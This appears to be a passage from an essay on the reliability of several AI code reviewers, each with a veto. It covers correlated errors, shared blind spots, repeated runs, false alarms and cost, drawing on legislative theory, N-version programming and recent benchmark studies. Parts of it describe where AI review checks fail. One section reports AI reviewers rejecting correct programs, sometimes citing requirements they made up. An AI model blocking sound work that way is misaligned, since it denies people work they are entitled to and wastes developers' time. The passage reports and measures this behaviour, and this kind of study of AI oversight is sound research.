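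Suppose that of 100 defective programs, a model always catches 45, always misses 5, and misses each of the other 50 half the time. One run misses 30 on average. Two runs both miss 17.5 on average, made up of the 5 that are always missed and a quarter of the other 50. The runs' errors have a correlation of about 0.4 entirely because some programs are harder than others, since the random choices in one run don't affect those in the other. A second run is useless only if the model would give the same verdict on each program every time, as it would if all randomness were removed and everything else stayed the same.

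Vermeule describes a similar effect in people. In experiments, people who estimated a quantity twice and averaged the two guesses came closer to the truth than with one guess. The benefit was larger when they waited before guessing again. The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler suggest that people's second guesses stay close to their first until their memory of the first fades. An AI model doesn't need to wait if its second run starts without the text of the first.

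Reviewers can also work from different material. One may see only the changed lines of a program, while another sees the whole program and its test results. The first will tend to miss defects that depend on code elsewhere, and the second may miss a small slip in a long file. Human institutions sometimes create such differences on purpose. In the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US president on the law, by unwritten rule one deputy prepares a draft opinion and a second deputy, with no earlier involvement, reviews it. Both want a correct opinion, but the second hasn't spent weeks getting used to the first one's reasoning.

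One reviewer can be prompted to look for security flaws and another to check the arithmetic. Vermeule would call these partial opinions, like that of a specialist whom a patient sees after a general practitioner. Together the reviewers can catch more errors because each spends its effort on fewer things. In Kohli's experiment, rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number of votes, which is some reason for caution. But rewording a question is a much smaller change than asking a different one, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from dividing the work.

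Using a different model as the reviewer is the most thorough option, because it can remove blind spots that come from training. If one model learned an outdated version of a programming library, another may have learned the current one. It is uncertain how often this happens. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different families, which suggests that many blind spots are shared across the industry or come from the questions themselves.

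A second run of the same model can catch errors the first missed, mainly because the two runs can differ in sampling, context and prompt. These are easy to vary, and most systems vary the sampling by default. A team that fixes all three removes most of the reasons for running the model twice.

### Politicians make mistakes too

One could object that if AI reviewers are exempt from the absorption rule because they err, legislators should be exempt too, since they also misread bills and overlook their consequences. Wilson's whole argument depends on legislators making such mistakes.

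The objection is correct, and evidence from the US Congress supports it. In *Voting in the Bicameral Congress*, Iaryczower, Katz and Saiegh (2012) point out that the standard spatial model treats legislation purely as a conflict over what people want, so a member has nothing to learn from how others voted. In their model, a bill can be of high or low quality, everyone prefers high-quality bills, and each member has some private but unreliable information about the bill's quality. Members still differ in how much evidence they need before voting yes.

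Iaryczower and colleagues fitted the model to bills the House of Representatives voted on between 1991 and 2006. The estimates imply that 40% to 50% of House members voted according to their private information. The Senate treated the size of the House majority as a sign of quality, and in effect required the support of about four-fifths of the House before approving a bill. Congress was about twice as likely to reject a good bill as to pass a bad one. These error rates come from the fitted model, since nobody graded the bills independently, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general picture. However, when the researchers fitted the spatial model to individual votes in the same data, it made large errors in predicting how bills would fare in the second chamber.

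In a 1997 book that Vermeule quotes, Tsebelis and Jeannette Money describe a second chamber as a "quality-control mechanism" that helps to discover mistakes, whatever its expertise. This doesn't contradict Tsebelis's counting Italy's two chambers as one, because that count concerned only their preferences. The second chamber still affects how many drafting errors end up in Italian law, as long as its members read the bills.

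The two models of behavior therefore differ in whether vetoes express preferences or fallible judgments, and either model can apply to people or machines. Suppose a company instructs three AI reviewers to accept different levels of risk, one strict, one lenient and one in between. If each applies its standard without error, the strict reviewer blocks everything that the other two would block, and the absorption rule applies exactly. If the strict reviewer can overlook a risk that the lenient one notices, the lenient one may block something that the strict one lets through.

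## The case that only the errors every reviewer misses matter

Under the any-veto rule, a defect gets through only if every reviewer misses it. Some defects get past one reviewer by bad luck, and additional reviewers will probably catch them. Others lie in a shared blind spot, a class of defects that every reviewer misses every time, so a hundred reviewers catch no more of them than one does. On a third view of AI reviewers, the size of this blind spot is what matters, and it can't be worked out from the average correlation between reviewers. This view combines Wilson's position on defects missed by bad luck with Bentham's position on those in the blind spot.

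### Two groups with the same correlation

In each of two hypothetical groups of reviewers, every reviewer misses half of all defects, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.25.

In the blind-spot group, no reviewer can catch 20% of the defects. Each reviewer catches 62.5% of the rest, independently of the other reviewers. One reviewer misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 50% of all defects, and two reviewers both miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375² = 31.25%.

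In the mixed group, a reviewer can catch any defect, but some are harder to catch than others. Each defect has its own probability p of getting past a reviewer, and for a given defect the reviewers err independently. Across defects, p follows a Beta(1.5, 1.5) distribution, so values near 0.5 are the most common and values very close to 0 or 1 are rare. The mean of p is 0.5, so one reviewer again misses half of all defects. Two reviewers both miss a defect with probability p², which averages 31.25%.

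If the misses were independent, two reviewers would both miss 25% of the errors. The excess of 6.25 points, divided by m(1 − m) = 0.25, gives the correlation of 0.25 in both groups.

The groups differ once there are more than two reviewers. In the blind-spot group, all n reviewers miss a share of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375ⁿ of the defects. In the mixed group, that share is the average of pⁿ, which equals (1.5/3) × (2.5/4) × (3.5/5) × …, with n factors.

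| Reviewers | Defects that all miss, blind-spot group | Defects that all miss, mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 21.6% | 16.4% |
| 8 | 20.0% | 7.4% |
| 16 | 20.0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 0.2% |

With eight reviewers, the blind-spot group lets through nearly three times as many defects as the mixed group. A ninth reviewer would catch about 2 more defects per 10,000 in the blind-spot group and about 100 more per 10,000 in the mixed group. Yet Kish's formula gives both groups of eight the same effective number of votes, 2.9.

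In the blind-spot group, the correlation of 0.25 is an average over two classes of defects and describes neither. On the invisible fifth of defects, all reviewers give the same verdict, so those after the first add no detection. On the other four-fifths, the reviewers err independently, and a second one catches 62.5% of what the first missed. Absorption can therefore be total on one class of defects and absent on another. Similarly, if two coalition parties had the same foreign policy but different tax policies, and parliament decided the two matters separately, the second party's veto would add nothing on foreign policy and perhaps a lot on tax.

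This affects how a team should spend its money. After four reviewers, the blind-spot group still lets through 21.6% of defects, and more reviewers of the same kind could remove at most 1.6 points of that. Making half of the invisible defects visible would remove almost 10 points. With only two reviewers, though, more than a third of the defects that get through are ones that another reviewer might catch, so a small group may still be far from the limit set by the blind spot.

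### Programs that fail on the same input

Software engineers faced this problem long before they had AI reviewers. In N-version programming, several people write a program from the same specification without talking to one another. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, cost was a major obstacle, and people have begun experimenting with it again now that AI models write programs cheaply. Its appeal depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, and each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million.

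Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random tests and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such tests.

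About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Others checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. One program with that mistake failed 231 times because of it, and another failed 37 times, always on tests where the first had failed too. The program with 231 failures was like a weaker reviewer that never catches anything a stronger one misses.

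These results are worrying if we count pairs of failures, but less so if we count only failures shared by every program. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same test, and that happened just twice. An alarm that went off whenever any two programs disagreed would have caught every failure in the experiment, except any mistake that all 27 programs shared with the reference program. Comparing the programs with the reference could not have revealed such a mistake, though Knight and Leveson thought one possible but very unlikely. Any test that checks reviewers only against one another will likewise miss errors they all share.

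Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

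Independence would give only the first term, so the covariance between two programs' failures is the variance in difficulty. This covariance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence, even though neither coin affects the other.

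The blind-spot group and the mixed group are both examples of this model, with p in place of θ. They have the same average difficulty and variance, so any pair of reviewers behaves the same way in both. The chance that n reviewers all miss a defect is the average of θⁿ. As n grows, this average shrinks toward the blind spot, the share of defects for which θ is exactly 1. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how programs fail together.

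Their calculations are for majority votes. In one hypothetical case, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and no input is so hard that more than 10% of programmers get it wrong. Five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but with this variation in difficulty it takes 17. In another case, some inputs are so hard that more than half of the programmers get them wrong, and no number of versions can bring the failure rate below about five in a million. Inputs that most programmers get wrong therefore set the minimum failure rate for majority voting. The minimum is lower under the any-veto rule, because a defect gets through only if every reviewer misses it.

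Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. A defect that is hard to find by one method may be easy to find by another, so the covariance depends on whether the same defects are hard for both.

Suppose one reviewer reads code and another runs it. For half of all defects, the reader misses 10% and the runner misses 50%, and for the other half these rates are reversed. Each reviewer misses 30% overall. Two readers would both miss 13% of defects, but a reader and a runner would both miss only 5%, which is less than the 9% expected if their misses were independent.

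Littlewood and Miller showed that using different methods makes several versions less likely to fail together. They also found the best way to divide the methods among the versions for certain systems that need only one version to succeed, but no equally simple rule for systems that need two out of three. Review under the any-veto rule is more like the first kind of system, since one correct objection is enough to stop a defect.

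### Jurors who see the same evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual argument for large panels, requires jurors to vote independently. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, object that jurors all base their votes on the same body of evidence rather than observing the truth directly. Under this assumption, they prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the court requires enough certainty, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

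Suppose a skillful forger has planted a letter that makes an innocent person look guilty. Twelve jurors may misread the evidence in different ways. A jury of a thousand will average out those mistakes, but all thousand have read the forged letter. The larger jury more reliably reaches the verdict that the evidence supports, which in this case is the wrong one.

For AI reviewers, the evidence is whatever the pipeline shows them. Suppose a program sends prices in cents to a billing service that expects dollars, and the reviewers see only the program. The same program would be correct if the service expected cents, so no reviewer can tell from the program alone whether it is defective, however capable its model is. One can prove that this blind spot exists without running any reviews, because the reviewers see identical material in both cases. Adding a model from another company would not remove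 it, but showing the reviewers the billing service's documentation might.

### Seventeen questions that defeated 67 models

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the share of questions, β, that every model in a large pool gets wrong. If a system always gives an answer from one of its models, whether by majority vote or by sending each question to the model that seems most suitable, its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. Similarly, reviewers under the any-veto rule can't block more than 1 − β of all defects, where β is now the share that they all miss.

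For two reviewers, the miss rates and the correlation determine β exactly. For three or more they don't, as the two earlier panels with a correlation of 0.375 showed, and Chen gives an example in which the pairwise correlations are all zero. Suppose three reviewers examine 100 defects, each misses 50, and each pair has 25 misses in common, as independence would predict. These figures fit two very different panels:

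- All three reviewers catch 25 of the defects, and exactly two of them miss each of the other 75. Someone always objects, so no defect gets through.
- Exactly one reviewer misses each of 75 defects, and all three miss the remaining 25. A quarter of the defects get through.

If the three reviewers' errors were fully independent, 12.5% of defects would get past all three. But even if a team found no correlation between any two reviewers, 25% of defects could still be getting past all three.

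Chen then tested real models, mainly on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems that require a written answer instead of a choice among options. Chen had answers from all 67 models for 330 of these problems. The models came from 21 developers and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. There were 17 problems, or 5.2% of the 330, that every model got wrong.

To find out what pairwise correlations would predict, Chen gave each model a hidden score on each problem and counted the model as wrong if its score fell below a threshold. The scores followed a joint normal distribution, with correlations chosen to match how often each pair of models failed together. This method predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2.3% of the problems, or roughly 8, but they all failed on 17. A simpler version with a single average correlation accurately predicted how often two models would fail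 together, but its prediction for all 67 was 2.5 times too low.

In such a model, as long as the correlations are below 1, some member of a large enough pool will get any given problem right, so the predicted β falls toward zero as the pool grows. Chen concludes that some problems make all the AI models fail for a common reason, which keeps β from falling to zero. The blind-spot group has the same pattern, and the pairwise figures don't show its limit.

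Seventeen problems are not many, and the 95% interval for β runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few faulty answer keys could also account for part of the excess, because a wrong key makes every model look wrong. Chen's test with programming problems is better protected against this because it included only problems for which a known correct solution passed the same tests, which rules out impossible problems as the explanation. All 18 models failed the same five of 63 hard problems, but five is an even smaller number, and the interval runs from 2.6% to 17.6%.

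The question format made a large difference. Of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, none was missed by all 52 models that answered them. When Chen removed the answer options, 18 models all missed 10 of 79 questions. Guessing is part of the reason, since in a large pool some model will usually pick the right option by luck.

Luck matters even more when reviewers can only approve or block. Suppose 32 reviewers each object to 5% of all items at random. At least one will object to 81% of the defects that none of them can see, and to 81% of all sound work. The share of defects blocked can therefore hide a blind spot, so it is better to count an objection only if it identifies the actual defect.

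Chen's results also give some support to the case for extra reviewers. The best single model got 54 of the 330 mathematics problems wrong, but for 37 of those, at least one of the other 66 models found the right answer, so most of its errors were not shared by every model. In a separate comparison on multiple-choice questions, the error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. If those figures held for reviewers that each miss 20% of defects, a second run of the same model would catch another 3.2% of all defects, and a different model would catch another 9.3%. However, Chen studied models answering questions, which is a different task from finding someone else's mistakes.

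### Bugs that maintainers fix

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, tested AI models on finding real software bugs. They took 20 open-source projects as they stood on January 1, 2025, and identified 2,457 existing bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models then searched the old versions for bugs. In the best run, a model found 20.8% of the 2,457.

The models reported thousands of other problems, and most seem to be real. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the findings that didn't match a maintainer's fix, though it may have been somewhat generous. One of the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. Where both reached a decision, they disagreed nine times, and each time the panel had accepted a finding the researcher rejected.

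Repeated runs of the same model overlapped much more with one another than with the maintainers' fixes. A run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reported 57% of what another run reported, but found only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Some of this gap could arise because models and maintainers concentrate on different types of bug, so Paina and colleagues also compared findings within each type. The overlap between runs was still a median of 6.3 times as large as the overlap with the maintainers, and at least 2.9 times as large for every type with enough bugs to compare.

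A bug that one model keeps missing tends to be hard for other models too, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. When nine runs of Luna all found a bug, another model had an 87% chance of finding it. When all nine missed it, the chance was 5%. If the other models had found the same number of bugs of each type but at random, the chance would have been between 12% and 17% in both cases.

The types of bug suggest a reason. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up about 19% of the models' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a supported kind of input made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only on a particular platform or that someone has to notice on the screen. The models mostly read code, while maintainers can also learn about bugs from people using the software. Littlewood and Miller's analysis suggests that a reviewer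 that runs the program as a user would find it could catch more of the missed bugs than another reviewer that reads the code.

Some of the apparent blind spot comes from the benchmark, which counts it as an error when a model misses a bug that should not be on the reference list. Paina and colleagues checked a sample of 100 bugs from the list by hand and rejected 12, for example because the bug did not yet exist in January 2025.

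Repeating runs of the same model also helped. One run of Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, found 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs on average, and five runs together found 26.7%. Five independent runs would have found about 58%. The four extra runs added nearly 11 points, about a quarter of what four independent runs would have added.

### When no reviewer has caught a defect so far

A critic of this third view can reply that nobody has ever observed a permanent blind spot. A blind spot is permanent only if reviewers miss the defects in it every time, and an experiment can only show that they have missed them so far. If nine independent runs miss a defect, a single run could still have up to a 28% chance of catching it, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 misses, the chance could still be as high as 3%.

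In the mixed group, 7.4% of defects get past all eight reviewers, but another reviewer could still catch any of them. A ninth reviewer would catch about one in seven, compared with about one in a thousand of the defects that the first eight missed in the blind-spot group. A team therefore learns more from the direct check, another review of known defects that earlier reviewers missed, than from correlations. If further reviews keep catching new defects, chance at least partly explains why the remaining ones were missed.

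Paina and colleagues' analysis of repeated runs supports the critic up to a point. The first five runs of Luna produced 5,689 distinct findings, and another five raised the total to 7,472. The researchers assumed that each possible finding has its own probability of appearing in a run, and compared three accounts of how those probabilities vary:

- If every finding were equally likely to appear, the ten runs would already have produced nearly all of a pool of 7,577. This fits the data very badly, because far too many findings appeared in only one run.
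- If the probabilities came from a beta distribution, as in the mixed group, the fit would be better but still poor.
- In a stable-beta process, there is a core of findings that most runs report and an unlimited supply of rarer and rarer ones. Only this account fits the data acceptably.

Under the stable-beta process, new findings keep arriving indefinitely, but more and more slowly. For Luna, doubling an already large number of runs would increase the total number of findings by only about 22%.

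Even so, the runs might never find every bug. The analysis covers everything the model reported, including its mistakes. As Paina and colleagues point out, a project contains a finite number of bugs, so if the list of findings grows forever, false findings must eventually make up nearly all of it. A bug that Luna never reports would not appear in these data, however many new findings arrived.

For a pipeline with a limited budget, the difference between a defect that reviewers rarely catch and one they can't catch may not matter. If a reviewer has a one in 1,000 chance of catching a defect, it takes about 700 independent runs to make a catch more likely than not. A team that has the budget for only eight runs should treat that defect as part of the blind spot, and so should a team whose reviewers have missed it in many readings.

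A team can also change the reviewer's setup, as well as the number of runs. When Luna searched each project in a single session with a basic prompt, it found 0.9% of the maintainers' bugs. When Paina and colleagues gave it a few files at a time, along with background on the project, it found 7.6%, and this rose to 17.3% with the highest reasoning setting they tried. The model was therefore able to find many of the bugs it had missed in the single session. A blind spot depends on the instructions, the material and the effort as well as the model, so a defect that every run misses under one setup may be easy to catch under another.

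## How many more defects another AI review catches, and at what cost

If reviewers built on the same model are equivalent to one reviewer, a second review by that model should catch no defects that the first missed. If each additional review still helps, the total number of defects caught should keep rising. If the reviewers share a blind spot, the total should rise for a while and then stop. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart by having AI models review work with known defects.

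### Eight readings of the same programs

Dong (2026) did this in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* with a reviewing system called CrossAudit. An AI model called the auditor reads a program and grades each problem it finds as a blocker or as advice. One blocker stops the program, and Dong combined several readings by the any-veto rule.

To get programs with known defects, Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write two solutions to each of 540 short programming problems. Each problem has two sets of tests, and Haiku saw only one. Dong threw out the 60 programs that failed the visible tests. Of the rest, 910 passed the hidden tests and 110 failed. These 110 defective programs had already passed one set of tests, so their defects are harder to find than most. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra then read all 110, along with 150 of the correct programs, eight times each without seeing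 the hidden tests.

A single reading blocked 10.7% of the defective programs on average, and eight readings together blocked 30.0%. If the seven extra readings had been fully absorbed, the figure would have stayed at 10.7%. Eight independent readings with the same catch rate would have blocked 1 − 0.893⁸, or 59.6%. The extra readings gave about 39% of the gain that independent ones would have.

They also blocked more correct programs, 16.0% in all. Dong reports that each additional percentage point of false alarms came with 1.68 more points of detection, which implies a false alarm rate of about 4.5% for a single reading.

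| | One reading, or eight fully absorbed | Eight readings, measured | Eight readings, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective programs blocked | 10.7% | 30.0% | 59.6% |
| Correct programs blocked | about 4.5% | 16.0% | about 31% |

The increase in false alarms was about 44% of what independent readings would have produced, close to the 39% for catches. So the readings overlapped about as much on correct programs as on defective ones. The worst case for repeated review, where the readings miss the same defects but raise different false alarms, did not happen here.

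The gains shrank but had not stopped by the eighth reading. Dong had decided in advance to call the curve flat if that reading added less than one point, and it added 1.9. Seventeen defective programs were blocked by only one of the eight readings and would have passed without it. The figures are rough because the 110 programs come from only 56 problems. The 95% interval for the 30.0% figure runs from 20.0% to 40.7%.

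A reviewer can also block a defective program without finding its defect. For one of the readings, Dong kept Terra's comments and had two AI raters check them. Terra had objected to nine defective programs but described the actual failure in only five to seven of them. The other objections were in effect false alarms about programs that happened to be defective. They still block the program, but its author then looks for the defect in the wrong place.

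### A reviewer that repeats itself

Dong also had Haiku read the same programs eight times at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model picks the likeliest word each time. Haiku's verdict varied between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective programs. The seven extra readings added 1.8 percentage points of detection, so the first reading absorbed them almost completely.

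Dong's figures imply that a single reading by Haiku blocked about 15.5% of the defective programs, more than a single reading by Terra. But eight readings by Haiku blocked only about 17.3%, while eight by Terra blocked 30.0%. A team that compared one reading from each could pick the worse model for repeated review. The temperature setting probably explains much of the difference, but Dong could not separate its effect from the model's, because neither model read these programs at both settings.

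A stronger Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, blocked 4 of the 110 defective programs in eight readings, also at temperature 0. Terra had missed three of those four in all eight of its readings. Sonnet blocked so few mostly because of how it graded problems. When Dong counted every comment, including advice, Sonnet had commented on 59.1% of the defective programs and Terra on 34.5%. Two reviewers can notice much the same problems and still veto different programs because they grade seriousness differently.

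### Other models, other instructions

Adding models raised detection further, but the tradeoff with false alarms was worse. Dong pooled eight readings by Terra, eight by Haiku and four by GPT-6 Astra, a larger OpenAI model. The 20 readings produced at least one block on 48.2% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones. Compared with Terra's eight readings alone, the pool raised detection by 18 percentage points and false alarms by 20.

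Changing the instructions helped more. Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests do not cover. With it, eight readings by Terra blocked 60.9% of the defective programs and 36.7% of the correct ones. The false alarm rate was about the same as the pool's, but Terra alone caught many more defective programs in fewer readings. Dong's sentence directed the auditor to look somewhere else, whereas Kohli's rewordings left the question the same.

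The 20 pooled readings left 57 of the 110 defective programs unflagged. Further readings, some by other models and some with the extra sentence, flagged 25 of the 57 and left 32, so at least 25 were not permanent blind spots. Two AI raters judged that 44 of the 57 defects depended on something the problem statement didn't specify. For example, a problem might ask for the longest word in a list without mentioning ties, while the hidden tests expect the last of the tied words. A reviewer cannot know that a program returning the first tied word counts as defective.

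Dong then tried to supply the missing information. For 32 of these programs, a model added a rule to the problem statement, and Terra reviewed the unchanged program again. Its correct diagnoses rose from zero to nine. All nine were in cases where the added rule agreed with the hidden tests. Terra diagnosed none of the 23 programs for which the rule completely contradicted the tests. The nine programs come from only five problems, and the result falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Still, it fits the earlier argument that when reviewers see the same incomplete material, they should be given more material rather than joined by more reviewers.

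Adding a checker of a different kind caught the most additional faults per false alarm. In a separate experiment with 280 small scientific data tables, half of which contained a planted fault, Dong used an ordinary program to test each table against its documentation. It caught 92 of the 140 faulty tables and flagged none of the clean ones. Four readings by the AI auditor caught another 20 and flagged 4 clean tables. The readings therefore raised detection by 14 percentage points and false alarms by 3, about three times the ratio for repeated readings of code. The program caught faults that a rule can describe, such as a negative weight. The auditor caught columns in the wrong order and values in the wrong units, such as an average atomic radius of 1.6 picometers, which it noted was physically impossible.

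### Repeated reviews of real code changes

Dong's programs were short exercises. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from 12 widely used Python projects. Human reviewers had requested changes in half of them, about 950 changes in total. *SWR-Bench* measured how many of those requests an AI review would also make.

Two reviews by the same model clearly do not duplicate each other. In five runs of one model, only 27 of the requested changes turned up in every review. Even the weakest model tested with this reviewing tool found about 80 in a single run, so most of the changes found by any one run were missed by at least one of the other four.

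Zeng and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model, write ten separate reviews of each pull request and merge them into one, leaving out points that looked wrong. The merged review found 30.4% of the requested changes, compared with 13.9% for a single review. About 17% of its comments matched a requested change, about the same proportion as for a single review. But it contained more comments, so the number that matched no requested change roughly doubled, from about 0.65 per pull request to about 1.4.

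Most of the benefit came from the first five reviews, while the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of runs. Five merged reviews by the cheap model cost about a third less than one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a slightly higher F1 (20.5 against 19.4), a score that combines detection with the share of correct comments. Some of the unmatched comments may have been reasonable suggestions that the human reviewers hadn't made, but the researchers read a sample of 100 and found that 48 came from misunderstanding the surrounding code.

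### A second run or a second model

Neither experiment shows whether a team with money for two reviews should run the same model twice or use two different models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written all 30 pieces. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%).

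Both pairs started with the same Opus review, which found 56 errors and missed 94. A second Opus review still found 8 of the missed errors, while a review by GPT-5.4 found 29, more than three times as many. Even the mixed pair found only 85 errors in total, whereas two independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have found about 96. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points.

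This experiment can't show that a different model brings a different perspective. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Opus reviews together, so it may have added more because it was the better reviewer. When Song paired two GPT-5.4 reviews, they found 76 of 145 errors, against 82 for the mixed pair, and that difference could easily be chance.

Song has no raw output from the Opus reviews, only files that another AI session transcribed. Song excluded one run of a related condition because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and describes the remaining Opus records as unverified. The three Opus runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best of them. An automatic matcher scored the reviews, and it could give credit for pointing at the right line for the wrong reason.

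A different model can also raise its own false alarms. Song classified 1,995 false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers. In 136 of them, the reviewer flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data.

AI reviewers of research papers also make overlapping errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that, among six reviewing systems tested on astrophysics papers with planted mistakes, the highest error correlation between any two was 0.54. At that correlation, the second of two equally good reviewers would catch 46% as many additional defects as it would if their errors were independent. Reviewing a paper cost $0.34 to $2.41, depending on the system.

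### Reviewers that rewrite the program

Many coding tools let the reviewer correct a program as well as object to it. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this on 116 medium and hard programming problems, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer that could not run any code then returned either the same program or a new version.

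| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs repaired | Working programs broken | Share passing, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% to 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% to 89.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% to 91.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% to 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired almost two-thirds of its own failing programs, which is evidence against the idea that a model can't see its own mistakes. Some repairs were trivial, though. One only removed formatting marks that had kept the testing software from reading the program. When Opus 4.7 reviewed its own programs, it fixed three and broke three. Its pass rate therefore stayed the same, which looks like absorption even though the review changed six outcomes.

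Review by a different model could also make the results worse. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it repaired three and broke 13. In the examples Xiang and colleagues read, reviewers that did harm tended to discard a working approach and start again, while those that helped fixed a single detail. They suspect that Opus had already checked its work more thoroughly, so any reviewer had less to find.

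Where review helped, each additional working program, after subtracting those the reviewer broke, cost only about $0.95 with GPT-5.5 as its own reviewer and $1.40 with Opus. These figures don't apply directly to a reviewer that can only veto, because it can't repair a bad program or replace a good one with a bad one.

### Correct work that reviewers reject

The downside of another veto depends mainly on how often reviewers object to correct work. Jin and Chen (2026) measured this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* using more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program. Five models had to judge whether a program met the task's requirements.

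On the largest set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 184 of the correct programs, or 35.9%, when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain its answer and suggest a fix, it rejected 451, or 87.9%. The number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. With the longer instructions, it thus caught at most 19 more faulty programs and wrongly rejected 267 more correct ones, about 14 for each extra catch. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of wrong rejections rose much less, from 34.7% to 39.6%.

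In almost half of the wrong rejections across all models, the reviewer claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the reviewer relied on a requirement it had made up. Requiring the reviewer to name a failing input, and then running the program on it, would therefore be a sensible filter.

Models newer than GPT-4o still have this problem. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on the code that engineers use to describe computer chips. Across all the reviews, the models missed only 28 of 504 real bugs, but they rejected about 22% of the correct designs. Adding a second reviewer to one with these error rates could raise detection by at most 5.6 percentage points, the share of bugs the first missed. If the two reviewers' false alarms were independent, at least one would reject 39% of correct designs.

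The wording of a reviewer's instructions also affects how many defects it catches and how many correct programs it blocks. Dong's auditor for scientific code was supposed to judge one step of a longer calculation, but its instructions opened with the whole problem. Over eight readings it blocked 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes on the grounds that a single step did not solve the entire problem. After Dong rewrote the instructions around the step, this fell to 36.0%, but the detection rate also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

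### Are the extra catches worth it?

In this worked example, a team can review all of Dong's 1,020 programs once or eight times. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a cost of $23.30 for 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5, or about 8.6 cents each. The example uses that price and assumes that a developer, at $80 an hour, spends 15 minutes on each blocked program checking whether the objection is right, which adds $20 per blocked program.

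| | One reading | Eight readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective programs blocked, of 110 | 12 | 33 | 21 |
| Correct programs blocked, of 910 | 41 | 146 | 105 |
| Price of the reviews | $88 | $704 | $616 |
| Developer's time | $1,060 | $3,580 | $2,520 |
| Total | $1,148 | $4,284 | $3,136 |

The seven extra readings cost $3,136 and block 21 more defective programs, so each extra catch costs about $150. The first reading costs about $96 per catch. On these assumptions, eight readings are worthwhile if the average missed defect does more than $150 of damage.

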